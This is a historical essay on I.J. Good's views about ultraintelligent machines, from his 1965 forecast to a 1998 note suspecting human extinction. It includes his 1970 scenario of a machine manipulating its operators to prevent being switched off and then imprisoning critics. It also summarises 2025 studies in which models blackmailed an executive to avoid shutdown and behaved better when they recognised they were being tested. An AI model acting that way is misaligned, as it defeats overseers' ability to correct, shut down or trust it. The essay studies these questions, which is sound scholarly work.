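Good moved to Virginia in 1967 and published a great deal there, mostly on statistics. The catalogue numbers in Virginia Tech's *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* (2003) rise by about a thousand between 1967 and 1984, though many of the entries are letters, reviews or notes of a page or two. Going by the titles, only a handful deal with what intelligent machines would do to society.

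Two of these papers bear most directly on his later fear, and their order fits poorly with a gradual loss of optimism. In 1970 he described how a machine could take control of a country, and he mentioned human extinction. In 1982, sixteen years before the note in which he suspected extinction, he gave a reason not to fear the machine.

### Why people could not simply switch it off

Good published the earlier paper in three versions. The journal article, *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), is a revision of a book chapter that came out in 1971 as "Some future social implications of computers". A shortened version, "Computers in the future: for better or worse", appeared in a university publication in spring 1970.

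In much of the article, Good reviewed the history of computers, sorted them into thirteen generations, the last five of which had not yet arrived, and discussed many future uses. He also repeated his forecast that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and emphasised its dangers as well as its promise.

Some people had suggested that the operators should be ready to cut off the machine's power. In a passage quoted by Muehlhauser, Good replied that the machine could prevent this in stages. It could recommend its own operators, advising that they be well paid and choosing older men, who would not worry about losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots. It could arrange for people to ridicule its opponents, the "neo-Luddites", as "Ludditeniks", and later, if necessary, have them imprisoned or executed.

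In the early stages, the machine gives advice that people follow because it seems sensible, so it doesn't need to use force or disobey anyone. For example, it seems reasonable to put a well-paid operator who isn't anxious about his job in charge of an expensive computer. By the time the machine does something that nobody would have agreed to, nobody is in a position to switch it off. In 1962 Good had imagined machines as political and economic advisers and had seemed fairly comfortable with the idea, but in 1970 he described how a machine could use that position to gain power.

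He concluded that people must watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians, and he added "if possible". In 1965 Good had relied on the machine being docile enough to explain how to control it. Here he wanted people to do some checking themselves, which is an improvement, but the comparison with politicians makes this look easier than it would be. Voters can judge politicians partly because politicians are no cleverer than they are and have rivals eager to expose them. A machine that could plan the takeover Good described could presumably also hide its motivation.

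The passage also weakens Vinge's complaint that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea. In 1993 Vinge argued that nobody could keep such a machine confined, because over time it could give its keepers "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. Muehlhauser lists this as a significant argument of that year, but Good had made much the same point 23 years earlier.

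Good also proposed an association to consider the matter. He argued that even if the machine was unlikely to arrive soon, its effects would be "so enormous, good or bad" that it was not too early to think about it. This argument uses expected utility better than his 1965 calculation did, which left out the chance of enormous harm. He hoped people would thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980, but he did not call for a halt to the research.

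In the same article he proposed "press-button peace", a scheme in which computers would help countries cooperate. So he expected computers to help prevent war, even as he explained how a machine might imprison its critics.

In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz, whom Muehlhauser also quotes, wrote that human survival may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine may take over and "render the human race redundant". He was clearly adapting the opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper, and he added the danger to Good's hope 24 years before Good amended the sentence himself.

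### A world with nobody left to be interested

In the 1970 article, Good also considered what would happen if the machines took over and "men became redundant and ultimately extinct". He wrote that the society of machines would continue in a complex and interesting way, but that it would apparently be pointless because no one would be there to take an interest. If machines cannot be conscious, the result would be "only a zombie world". Philosophers use "zombie" for something that behaves as if it were conscious but experiences nothing.

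In 1965 Good had warned only that humanity might become "redundant". Here he treated redundancy as a stage on the way to extinction. He had published the idea of human extinction, and nearly used the word, 28 years before the 1998 note. But the sentence begins with "if", and Muehlhauser's extract contains no estimate of how likely the takeover was.

Good thought that such a world of zombies would be preferable to many human societies. It would have a utility of zero, while in his view those societies, in which most people lived in misery and a few in luxury, had negative utility.

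Some invented figures make the reasoning clearer. Suppose a society has 100 people. Ninety live in misery, at −2 each, and ten live in luxury, at +5 each:

utility of the unequal society = (90 × −2) + (10 × 5) = −130

utility of the zombie world = 0

On these figures the zombie world is better by 130. But if all 100 people had modestly happy lives, at +1 each, the total would be +100 and their extinction would be a loss. Good was comparing the zombie world with the worst societies, and he wasn't recommending extinction. Still, someone very afraid of extinction probably wouldn't have stopped to explain why some alternatives were worse.

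The following year he published "Human and machine intelligence: comparisons and contrasts" in *Impact of Science on Society*, a Unesco journal. Virginia Tech lists a French version and a 1972 reprint in the journal *RUR*, presumably named after Karel Čapek's play in which robots destroy the human race. Judging by its title, the paper is more a comparison of abilities than a warning.

Christopher Evans also interviewed Good for the January 1979 issue of the popular science magazine *OMNI*. The interview is a risky source for Good's exact views, because he noted in his own list that the magazine had mistakenly left out his corrections to the transcript. He wrote to the magazine to point out the errors, and in August it printed another letter from him, headed "Newts in Dark Caves".

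### A machine that works out ethics for itself

Good had hoped that people would settle on safeguards by 1980. In 1982 he proposed one himself in *Ethical machines* (reprinted as Good, 1986), a six-page paper in the proceedings of a workshop on machine intelligence. He thought an ultraintelligent machine could be ethical, able to infer consistent theories of ethics from human examples and discussion, and he gave that as a reason for not fearing it.

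The obvious alternative was a short list of rules. The best known was the Three Laws of Robotics, which the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov introduced in the 1940s. Under the first law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. Under the second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. Under the third, it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two.

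Good accepted Asimov's laws as a starting point but objected that they are qualitative, while many moral problems are about quantities, such as how to divide scarce resources. Suppose a hospital has three doses of a drug and ten patients who need it. Asimov's robot may not let anyone come to harm through inaction, but seven patients will go without the drug whatever it does. The laws do not specify whether it should favour the youngest, the sickest or those with the best chance of recovery.

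Obedience is not enough, because a robot that asks the doctor what to do will be only as fair as the doctor, and if two doctors disagree it needs some way to choose between them. The problem gets worse as the machine gets more powerful. A dictator with a perfectly obedient ultraintelligent machine has solved the problem of control, but everyone else has good reason to be afraid. The First Law would forbid the machine to injure people directly, but much political harm comes from laws, prices and appointments, and a robot would need a theory of harm to recognise it.

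Good wanted the machine to learn from many examples of conduct that people had called ethical, along with discussions of ethics, and to look for general theories that fitted them. It might find that people praise those who keep promises but also praise a doctor who breaks a lunch appointment to save a life. A theory that ranks saving a life above keeping an appointment fits both cases and can be applied to new ones. Good had practical uses in mind, such as advising doctors and searching legal literature, as well as more distant ones.

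The examples would also reflect the prejudices of the people who chose them. In a slave-owning society, a machine that looked only at conduct respectable people approved of might conclude that it is ethical to return a runaway slave to his owner. Good's inclusion of discussions helps, since a record of the arguments would include the objections of those who thought slavery wrong. The demand for consistency also helps, because it is hard to condemn kidnapping consistently while making an exception for slaves. But a machine can remove that inconsistency by giving up either the exception or the general rule.

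### What doctors' decisions reveal about their values

Good had already worked on a smaller problem of this kind. In 1970 he and the physician W. I. Card published a paper on estimating the "implicit utilities" of medical consultants, the senior specialists in British hospitals. An implicit utility is the value a person must place on an outcome for their actual decisions to make sense. Virginia Tech lists four more papers by Card and Good on the logic of medicine, published between 1971 and 1974.

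A computer needs such values because a decision depends on values as well as facts. Albert (1978), in *Decision Theory in Medicine*, pointed out that the diagnostic programs of the time often stopped after finding the most probable disease. Because they ranked diseases by probability alone, they in effect treated every disease as equally important, although some are trivial and others are fatal.

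Albert described a method of finding out a person's values by offering them gambles. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C has to choose between B for certain and a gamble that could bring either A or C. The odds at which the person cannot decide show where B lies between the other two. If a patient cannot choose between living with a bad leg and having an operation with a 90 per cent chance of a full cure and a 10 per cent chance of death, the bad leg has a value of 0.9 on a scale from death (0) to health (1).

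Card and Good wanted to avoid such questions by calculating the values from what consultants decided in various circumstances.

Albert's umbrella example shows how to work out a person's choices from their values, and their values from their choices. He gave staying dry under an umbrella a value of 1, getting wet 0, carrying an umbrella for nothing 0.9, and walking in dry weather without one 1. If the chance of rain is 50 per cent, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.95 and leaving it at home 0.50. A person with these values would start taking the umbrella once the chance of rain passed 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. An observer who doesn't know the values but notices that the person takes the umbrella whenever the forecast is above 9 per cent can infer that this person thinks getting wet is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing.

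Doctors face a similar choice when they are not sure whether a patient is ill. *How do physicians decide to treat* uses the example of a sore throat that may come from a streptococcal infection. An antibiotic will help if it does, but otherwise the patient gets the side effects without any benefit. There should be some probability of infection at which the doctor has no preference between treating and not treating, and above it the doctor treats.

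*The threshold model revisited* sets out the algebra, which goes back to the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. They published it in 1975, five years after Card and Good's paper. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, and let *U*₁ to *U*₄ be the values of the four possible results:

expected utility of treating = *p* × *U*₁ (ill and treated) + (1 − *p*) × *U*₂ (healthy and treated)

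expected utility of not treating = *p* × *U*₃ (ill and untreated) + (1 − *p*) × *U*₄ (healthy and untreated)

At the threshold the two are equal. Rearranging them gives:

*p* × (*U*₁ − *U*₃) = (1 − *p*) × (*U*₄ − *U*₂)

The first bracket is the benefit of treating someone who is ill, and the second is the harm of treating someone who is healthy. So:

benefit ÷ harm = (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

Suppose a doctor starts prescribing once the probability of infection reaches 0.2. The benefit must then be 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 times the harm, so that the two sides balance: 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. Only this ratio fits the doctor's habit, though the doctor may never have thought of it and might reject it if asked.

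| Probability at which the doctor starts treating | Implied benefit of treating an ill patient, if the harm of treating a healthy one is 1 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.25 |

An observer will seldom see the exact threshold, but single decisions narrow the range of possible values. A docter who treats a patient with a 30 per cent chance of infection must think the benefit is at least 2.3 times the harm. If the same doctor declines to treat at 10 per cent, he or she must think the benefit is at most 9 times the harm. Further cases between 10 and 30 per cent would bring these limits closer together.

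The decisions may also not fit any values. Green and Osband (1989), in *A Revealed Preference Theory for Expected Utility*, showed how to test for this when a doctor chooses among several treatments and the probabilities vary from patient to patient. Each choice gives a set of linear inequalities, like the two limits above. If the inequalities have a solution, the observer can use it to construct utilities that explain the choices. If not, the doctor is not maximising expected utility. A doctor who treats at 10 and 30 per cent but not at 20 fails the test, because treating at 10 per cent implies a ratio of at least 9, while declining at 20 per cent implies a ratio of at most 4.

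This is a difficulty for a machine that is supposed to find a consistent theory in human conduct. People are inconsistent, so the machine has to treat some of their decisions as mistakes, and it needs a reason for choosing which ones.

Another difficulty is that a decision depends on beliefs as well as values. Suppose the true probability of infection is 0.2 but the doctor thinks it is 0.4 and is only just willing to treat. The doctor's real ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. An observer who uses the true probability will calculate a ratio of 4 and greatly overestimate how keen the doctor is on antibiotics. People often misjudge probabilities in this way. Albert reported that people in gambling experiments consistently overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones.

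Asking doctors for their estimates may not help much, because they are poor at giving them. Boland and Lehmann (2010), in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, therefore derived treatment thresholds from doctors' recommendations without asking for any probabilities. They had in mind cases such as raised pressure in the eye, where a large trial had found new risk factors for doctors to consider. Their approach is close in spirit to Card and Good's, and shows that the idea was still useful forty years later. Their method can show how a doctor responds to a patient's measured risk, but a doctor who misjudges that risk may still appear to have different values.

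A doctor's motives are not all ethical, either. Green and Osband mentioned that the doctor's pay and the prestige of carrying out an advanced operation might influence the choice of treatment. An observer who ignored these would mistake a desire for fees for concern about the disease. In 1982 Good required the examples to be of conduct people *call* ethical. This partly solves the problem, because people do not usually praise a doctor they know operated to earn more money, but they may praise one whose motive they don't know.

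Researchers have since developed the general idea for machines. For example, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from observed behaviour, and developers train chatbots on people's choices between rival answers.

### Adding up different people's utilities

Even a perfect record of one doctor's values would not settle how a machine should weigh one patient against another. Good turned to a Bayesian form of utilitarianism for this, the view that the right act is the one that brings the greatest total good. Since the results of an act are uncertain, the machine would choose the act with the highest expected utility, counting everyone affected. He recognised four difficulties with this approach.

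Card and Good's method recovers only the ratios within one person's values, so it cannot determine how to scale one person's values against another's. Suppose Ann would gain 4 units of utility from the last hospital bed and Bob would gain 3, so Ann should get it. But the size of Bob's unit is arbitrary. If the machine doubles all of Bob's figures, it will still predict every choice he makes for himself, because his choices depend only on the ratios between them. Bob now gains 6 units and gets the bed. The machine needs some other basis for judging that Ann's pain is as bad as Bob's.

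Someone has to decide whose utilities go into the total, and the same machine will make different recommendations depending on whom its owners include. For example, a hospital that counts only its own patients may buy up the whole supply of a drug, while a health service that counts everyone will share it.

An economist might discount future benefits by 3 per cent a year, which makes one life today worth about 19 lives a century from now. Many philosophers think a life should count the same whenever it occurs. The choice greatly affects how bad extinction is. A machine that kept everyone now alive comfortable but let them be the last generation would have done little wrong if only those people count, but about the worst thing possible if everyone who might otherwise live also counts.

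If suffering is bad, a cow's suffering should presumably count for something, but nobody knows how much weight to give it. A similar question arises about machines. In his 1970 article, Good had made the value of a world without people depend on whether its machines were conscious. If they were conscious, were happier than people, and needed less food and space, a machine that added up everyone's utility might decide that it ought to replace us.

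This last possibility is a serious problem for Good's reassurance because the machine has not malfunctioned. It has inferred a consistent theory, worked out the consequences, and acted on them. Good might have replied that a theory with such a consequence does not fit what people call ethical, and that a machine that learned from human examples would reject it. That is a reasonable answer, but it requires someone to decide when the examples should take precedence over the machine's calculations.

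### Building the machine first

In the 1982 paper, as Muehlhauser quotes it, Good wrote that "after 2500 years, the philosophical problems are nowhere near solution". He asked whether people had to solve them before they could design an adequate ethical machine. One approach that he thought "cannot be ruled out" was to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it for the answers.

This has the same weakness as Good's 1965 proviso about docility, but the wording is more cautious. He also proposed learning from examples, which does not require people to have solved philosophy either.

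Asking a machine about ethics has some merit, because it can answer without having any power to act on its answers, just as a philosopher can write about taxation without running the treasury. People would need the machine to be honest, which is a weaker requirement than being good. If it found an argument that nobody had thought of in 2,500 years, people could judge the argument for themselves.

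But people would find a moral theory harder to judge than a mathematical proof, because there is no agreed procedure for checking one, and a very clever machine might make a false theory extremely persuasive. Good's story about the power switch began with a machine that only gave advice.

### Whether a machine that knows ethics will act on it

Good's reason for not fearing the machine depends on the claims that an ultraintelligent machine could work out what is ethical and that it would behave accordingly. The first follows fairly easily from his definition, since the machine far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including moral reasoning. The second doesn't follow from the definition, because a machine could understand what is ethical and still not do it, just as a successful swindler usually understands what honesty requires.

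The best case for the second claim is that people would write the ethical theory into the machine's program. A pocket calculator follows the rules of arithmetic without any motive because its makers built it to, and an ethical machine might follow its theory in the same way. Some philosophers would add that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have at least some inclination to avoid it. If this is true of machines as well as people, a machine that really understood ethics could not be wholly indifferent to it.

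The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against relying on any such connection. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he defended the orthogonality thesis, which is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He imagined a machine that pursues its goal of making people happy by putting electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. The machine may understand that its makers did not mean this, but its goal is to make people happy as the program defines happiness, not to do what its makers meant.

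In Bostrom's view, learning about human values makes a machine more capable but not necessarily morally better. Good's 1970 scenario illustrates this. To get control of its switch, the machine has to know that older men worry less about losing their jobs and that the public will laugh at people called "Ludditeniks". A machine that had studied human ethics closely would be better at this, because it would know which of its steps people were likely to resent. Good had told his readers to watch the machines' motivation, so it is odd that twelve years later he took comfort in their understanding of ethics.

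If people could write the theory into the program, that would answer Bostrom, because the theory would then be the machine's goal. Good, however, expected the first ultraintelligent machine to learn by reward and punishment, not from a program that people had written line by line. Its trainers could reward it for behaving ethically, but they couldn't inspect its goal. It might have learned to do what is right or to do what earns the reward, and in ordinary cases it would behave the same way with either goal.

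Experiments on language models now give some evidence about this. These models are a rough version of what Good proposed, because they learn from a huge amount of human writing, including a great deal about right and wrong, and most can explain clearly why blackmail is unethical.

In June 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which they gave 16 models control of email at invented companies. In one test, a model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of trials, and several models from other companies did so in about 80 per cent or more. Some models wrote in their reasoning that what they were about to do was unethical, and then did it. When the researchers told them directly not to use personal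 information as leverage, the models blackmailed the executive less often but did not stop.

The researchers had designed the story so that the model had few other ways to avoid being replaced, and they knew of no case in which a model had behaved like this in real use, so the percentages don't show how often models misbehave. But the claim is that a machine that understands ethics will act on it, and a few clear exceptions are enough to show that this isn't generally true of the models tested. A defender of Good could still say that these models were far from ultraintelligent and that a better understanding of ethics would have influenced them more. Bostrom would reply that a better understanding also makes a machine better at getting whatever else it wants.

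Another 2025 experiment is more encouraging. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models to read a short set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as withholding information they should have passed on. The rate fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

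Training can do a lot to make a model act on principles it can state, which is roughly what Good needed. After the training, however, the models recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself made them behave better. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving well when they think they are being watched.

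## The 1998 autobiographical note and where it comes from

In 1982 Good was still giving a reason not to fear the ultraintelligent machine. He leaned the other way in a biography of himself that he wrote in 1998 and never published. Barrat first made part of it public in 2013, four years after Good's death, when he printed five sentences from it. Those sentences are much of the evidence for Good's later fear, so it matters how Barrat got them, what they claim and whether anything else Good said in his last years supports them.

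### How the note came to light

Barrat went to Blacksburg, Virginia, soon after Good died to ask his friends how he had come up with the idea of an intelligence explosion. One of them was Leslie Pendleton, who became Good's assistant in 1980, after he had gone through ten secretaries in thirteen years. Good wanted to marry her. She did not want to marry him, but she became his closest friend, looked after his papers, and gave the eulogy at his funeral.

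Barrat asked Pendleton whether Good had ever discussed the intelligence explosion, and whether a computer could save the world again. She said that he had changed his mind, but that she would have to look through his papers to say more. On Barrat's last day in town she remembered the occasion. The IEEE Computer Society had given Good its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998 and had asked him for a biography as part of his acceptance speech. He sent one in, but no one read it aloud at the ceremony. Pendleton gave Barrat a copy with some other papers he had asked for, and he read it before driving home.

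Barrat thought that probably only Pendleton knew the note existed. That is hard to reconcile with Barrat's own account, because if Good submitted the note, somebody at the IEEE presumably received it. Barrat names no other witness to what happened at the ceremony, so that part of the story probably comes from Pendleton too. The award itself is not in doubt. The IEEE Computer Society praised Good's codebreaking and his work on early computers in its citation but did not mention the 1965 article, so Good seems to have brought that up of his own accord.

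Pendleton is a good witness because she knew Good for almost thirty years and mentioned his change of mind before she had found the note. But Barrat reports no conversation in which Good told her that he was afraid of machines. It turned out that she had been trying to remember the note, so her memory and the note may be a single piece of evidence.

Golde Holtzman, a fellow statistician who had dinner with Good every Saturday, told Barrat that three things stirred Good's feelings: the Second World War, the Holocaust and Britain's treatment of Turing. He did not list intelligent machines. Barrat quotes Holtzman on Good's belief in God but reports nothing from him about a change of mind on machines, and does not say whether he asked about one. If Good had regularly talked about extinction, Holtzman would probably have mentioned it, but Good could have held the opinion without dwelling on it.

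### What Good wrote

The passage begins with the opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper. He says these were his words "during the Cold War", which suggests that he was thinking of nuclear war when he wrote that human survival depended on an ultraintelligent machine. He does not say that the end of the Cold War changed his mind.

He then writes that he "now suspects" that "extinction" should replace "survival". In the next two sentences he uses "thinks" instead: he thinks that competition between countries makes it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he thinks "we are lemmings". Good spent his life grading degrees of belief, so the difference in verbs is probably deliberate. He was fairly confident that machines would take over and less confident that people would die out as a result. Machines in control of the world might keep people alive, and the printed passage gives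 no argument that they would not. In 1970 he had sketched one way a takeover could lead to extinction, with people first becoming redundant.

Good's remark about lemmings relies on the popular belief, which biologists reject, that these small Arctic rodents follow one another over cliffs to their deaths. In the legend, no enemy drives them to it. Good was blaming people for the outcome, and he did not describe the machines as hostile.

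In the last sentence, Good says that man will probably construct "the deus ex machina in his own image". The Latin phrase means "god from the machine". In ancient plays, a crane lowered an actor dressed as a god onto the stage to resolve a plot that the characters could not. Good was joking that the god would now be a machine, and reversing the Book of Genesis, in which God makes man in his own image.

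The sentence about a deus ex machina made "in his own image" comes from the opening summary of the 1965 article. Good introduces it in the note with "He said also" because he was quoting himself. In the article, he was discussing his forecast of a machine built around a neural network, so the phrase "in his own image" meant that the first machine would work somewhat like a human brain. A deus ex machina also comes to the rescue, which suits the article's hopeful opening better than it suits the note. In the note, the sentence comes straight after the lemmings, so it sounds like a warning that the machine will share our vices. Good may have wanted readers in 1998 to find a darker meaning in it, but the sentence is not evidence of a new opinion.

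### What the change of one word does

Good's 1965 sentence means that people will die out if they don't build the machine early, but it leaves open whether they will survive if they do.

Replacing "survival" with "extinction" makes early construction of the machine a necessary condition of extinction, which would mean that people who do not build it early will not die out. The new wording does not imply that the machine will kill anybody.

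| Outcome | Does the 1965 sentence allow it? | Does the amended sentence allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| People build the machine early and survive | Yes | Yes |
| People build the machine early and die out | Yes | Yes |
| People do not build it early and survive | No | Yes |
| People do not build it early and die out | Yes | No |

Taken literally, the sentences disagree only about a world without the machine. In 1965 Good thought such a world was doomed, and in 1998 he suspected that it would be safe. This change removes the premise of his 1965 case for building the machine, so the danger he had mentioned all along becomes a reason not to build it.

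Good can hardly have meant the amended sentence literally, though. It would imply that no asteroid, plague or nuclear war could cause human extinction, and a careful statistician would not have believed that. But nobody would say that extinction depends on the machine unless they thought the machine was likely to cause it. Good probably wanted a neat correction to a famous sentence, and he used the next sentence to explain what he feared.

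The correction also leaves the word "early" in place. The original sentence gave a reason to hurry, but the amended one makes extinction depend on early construction, so anyone who believed it would want to delay the machine for as long as possible. Good does not recommend delay in the printed passage, presumably because he thought that competing countries would not do it. In 1965 he had described a danger that people could avoid by building the machine, whereas by 1998 the danger was that they would build it, and he did not believe that they could stop themselves.

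### Whether the printed text is reliable

Barrat's chapter contains several slips. He places Good in Hut 18 at Bletchley Park, but Good told Banks it was Hut 8, and Virginia Tech's obituary also gives Hut 8. He gives Good's year of birth as 1915 instead of 1916, and his age when he moved to Virginia as 52 instead of 50. He dates the work on the Perceptron to 1960, at least a year too late. He credits Turing and his colleagues with designing Colossus, whereas a longer biography from the IEEE Computer Society names Newman and Flowers as the principal designers.

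These mistakes concern background that Barrat had to piece together from other people's accounts. Copying sentences from a sheet of paper is easier, and readers can check his accuracy at it because his chapter also quotes Good's interview with Banks. He reproduces Good's joke about God and coincidences word for word. He also accurately quotes a remark that neural networks were as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine, but he stops halfway through the sentence without marking the cut. The omission does no harm there, since Good only went on to say that brains use both methods. These quotations suggest that the wording of the note is probably right, and that the greater risk is that Barrat may have left something out.

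Barrat marks one omission in the passage he quotes from the note, between the title of the 1965 article and the word "began". He marks none after that, so the sentences about extinction, takeover and lemmings seem to stand together as Good wrote them. Barrat describes the rest of the note only briefly, as a summary of Good's life with an account of his work with Turing. Readers who rely on the printed passage cannot tell whether Good added a hopeful qualification a few lines later.

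There is little reason to suspect that someone else wrote the note. Its quotation about the deus ex machina matches the 1965 article down to the capital letter in "Man", although that line is much less famous than the article's opening sentence. The playful third person is also typical of Good. In his curriculum vitae, which Virginia Tech (2004) put online, he wrote of his childhood discoveries in mathematics that "Good cannot legally prove this statement but he can defend it". He also wrote that the president of the American Statistical Association, not George Bush, had invited him to give a "President's Invited Paper".

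No full copy of the note seems to be in print. The obvious place to look for one is the university library in Blacksburg, where Virginia Tech keeps thirty-six bound volumes of articles, interviews, correspondence and lectures that Good compiled himself. The collection covers 1925 to 2004, so it could include the note. Virginia Tech's summary of the contents, *Irving J. Good Papers*, also mentions a videotape, a list of publications and some letters, and states that the collection is open for research. Neither description names the note, but a short description of thirty-six volumes is unlikely to include every item.

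More papers have arrived since Barrat's visit. According to the collection guide by Bochain, Glenney and Dietz (2013), *Irving J. Good Papers, 1925-2004*, the library finished arranging the original papers in May 2013 and processed a further donation in June 2016. The British Library also has some of Good's papers, but according to SNAC, an online directory of archives, they date from 1956 to 1989, too early to include the 1998 note.

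The IEEE Computer Society's own web pages on Good lack the passage, although the society had asked him for the biography. This is no evidence against the note, because both texts on those pages appear to predate 1998, when he wrote it. The society's profile is evidently an older text with the award added, since its list of honours stops in November 1990 and it omits his retirement in 1994. The longer biography on the society's history site probably comes from *Computer Pioneers*, a 1995 book by J. A. N. Lee, for which Good's own list includes a biography dated October 1994.

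### The search for a second statement

Good gave his fullest late interview to Banks on 23 December 1993, and the journal published it in 1996. The conversation filled three tapes. The 1965 article came up once, when Good explained what had provoked him to write it. He recalled suggesting that artificial nerve cells might communicate by tiny radio transmitters, which would save a great deal of wiring. He did not mention the sentence about survival, and he expressed no worry about machines anywhere in the interview.

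Good's only comment about stopping a technology was a joke about the followers of Pythagoras, who tried to keep irrational numbers secret and, according to legend, murdered a man who revealed them. Good called this "one of the earliest cases of a ban on new technology" and supposed that the Pythagoreans were fundamentalists.

Banks did not ask what intelligent machines would do to humanity, so Good's failure to mention the danger is not strong evidence that he saw none. The two topics he said he most wanted to work on are more telling: numerical patterns in the masses of subatomic particles, and how to measure legal responsibility. If he already feared that machines would wipe out the human race, he was not choosing his research topics because of it.

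Two other interviews from the period are mainly about the war. Lee and Holtzman (1995), in *50 Years After Breaking the Codes*, published conversations they recorded in 1991 with Good and his wartime colleague Donald Michie. Both men also appear in the Computer History Museum's 1992 video *From codebreaking to computing*. The museum's description mentions artificial intelligence only in the final part, where Michie talks about the origins of the research.

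Good also kept a thorough list of his own output, which Virginia Tech issued in June 2003. It even includes a telephone interview with a radio station and an unpublished letter called "Bibble Babble", so it is slightly surprising that the 1998 autobiographical note is missing. But this is the shorter version of the list, and it skips many numbers, including several around 1998, so Good may have recorded the note in a fuller one.

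None of the titles from 1987 onwards indicates a warning about machines. The only title containing the word "extinction" is that of a 1991 paper on families of marine and invertebrate life. A few entries might still contain something relevant. In November 1991 Good gave a talk on "Intelligence and creativity". In 1997 he wrote an endorsement for the dust jacket of George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a book on the evolution of global intelligence, so he was thinking about machine intelligence the year before the note. In 2001 he contributed an entry to a "Millennium Time Capsule", which he noted people would open in 50 or 100 years, so historians will not be able to use it for some time.

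Good did not repeat the fear in his 2004 curriculum vitae, which runs to several pages and lists his Computer Pioneer medal but mentions neither the ultraintelligent machine nor any change of mind. The best outside support for the note is the Independent's 2009 obituary, which said that Good "occasionally suspected" that computers might eventually become dangerous. The obituary appeared four years before Barrat's book, so its writer did not get the idea from there, but may have seen the note itself. Its claim is much milder than the note's, because it describes only an occasional suspicion of danger and does not mention human extinction.

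### What might have changed his mind

The end of the Cold War is the only explanation with any support in Good's own words. He connected the old sentence with the Cold War, but it is conjecture that he gave up the sentence because the Cold War had ended. This explanation fits the literal meaning of the correction, since people who no longer expect a nuclear war have less need of a machine to save them. It does not explain why he became more afraid of the machine. If anything, the collapse of one of the two superpowers should have eased the international competition he gave as his reason.

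Progress in computing may explain Good's fear, but this is conjecture. The timing is suggestive, because IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, and Good was a strong player who had worked on chess programs. But Good doesn't connect his fear with chess or any other advance in the note. The field had also moved more slowly than he expected, which should have made the danger seem more distant. In 1965 he had thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive before 2000, but by 1998 nobody was close to building one.

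The suggestion that old age made Good gloomy when he wrote the note is conjecture, and there is no sign that his mind was failing. He was 81 for nearly all of 1998, and in 1993 he had told Banks that he was probably too old to learn the physics he needed for his work on particles. But Virginia Tech's list has more than a dozen items from 1998, including a 44-page report on words like "bibble-babble" and several replies to people who thought they had refuted Einstein.

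Good's taste for provocation is well documented. He published a paper with a co-author called K. Caj Doog, whose name is "Good Jack" backwards, and he told Banks, "Don't knock wild speculation." Reversing the meaning of a famous sentence by changing one word is the kind of trick he enjoyed, and he may have wanted to tease an audience of computer pioneers. But this explanation for the note is conjecture, and he often meant his playful ideas seriously. From 1968 to 1980 he edited a column of what he called "partly-baked ideas" for the magazine of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. The column contained about 800 of these ideas, including a proposal for DNA fingerprinting.

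## Good's reason for pessimism: competition between countries

In the 1998 note Good gave one reason why people could not stop the machines from taking over, and he gave it in a single clause: international competition. He did not explain how competition would have that effect. The steps below are a reconstruction, and he might not have accepted all of them:

1. A country with an ultraintelligent machine will have a great advantage over countries without one.
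2. Every country that can build such a machine will therefore build it, whatever the others do.
3. The machines will take over.
4. People will die out.

Competition between countries is a reason to think that somebody will build the machine, but it is not enough to show that the machine will take over. A world government with no rivals could also build one, and could either keep or lose control of it. Good described a possible takeover in his 1970 story about the power switch, but he did not repeat it in the passage Barrat printed. In that passage, he says only that he suspects the machine will cause human extinction.

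### A game between two countries

An invented example shows when competition would make building unavoidable. Two countries must each decide whether to build the machine. If only one builds it, leading is worth 20 to that country and trailing is worth −10 to the other. If both build it, they tie at 0. A catastrophe costs each of them 100, even if one of them built nothing. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if one country builds and 15 per cent if both do. The expected utilities are:

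building alone = (0.9 × 20) + (0.1 × −100) = 8

trailing = (0.9 × −10) + (0.1 × −100) = −19

both building = (0.85 × 0) + (0.15 × −100) = −15

If both countries refrain, each gets 0. If only one builds, it gets 8 and the other gets −19. If both build, each gets −15. Each country does better by building whatever its rival does, so both build and get −15, although they could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is the best case for Good's claim because both countries may build even if they fully understand the danger.

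The result changes if the danger is greater. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one country builds and 25 per cent if both do:

| What the two countries do | Expected utility at 10% and 15% danger | Expected utility at 20% and 25% danger |
|---|---|---|
| This country builds alone | 8 | −4 |
| This country trails | −19 | −28 |
| Both build | −15 | −25 |
| Both refrain | 0 | 0 |

A country should now refrain if it expects its rival to refrain, because building alone brings −4, but it should still build if it expects its rival to build. Mutual restraint is therefore stable as long as each trusts the other. On these figures, a country does better to refrain only if it thinks the chance that its rival will refrain is above 3 in 7, or about 43 per cent. With less trust, both build, each only because it expects the other to. Good's remark about lemmings fits this version better.

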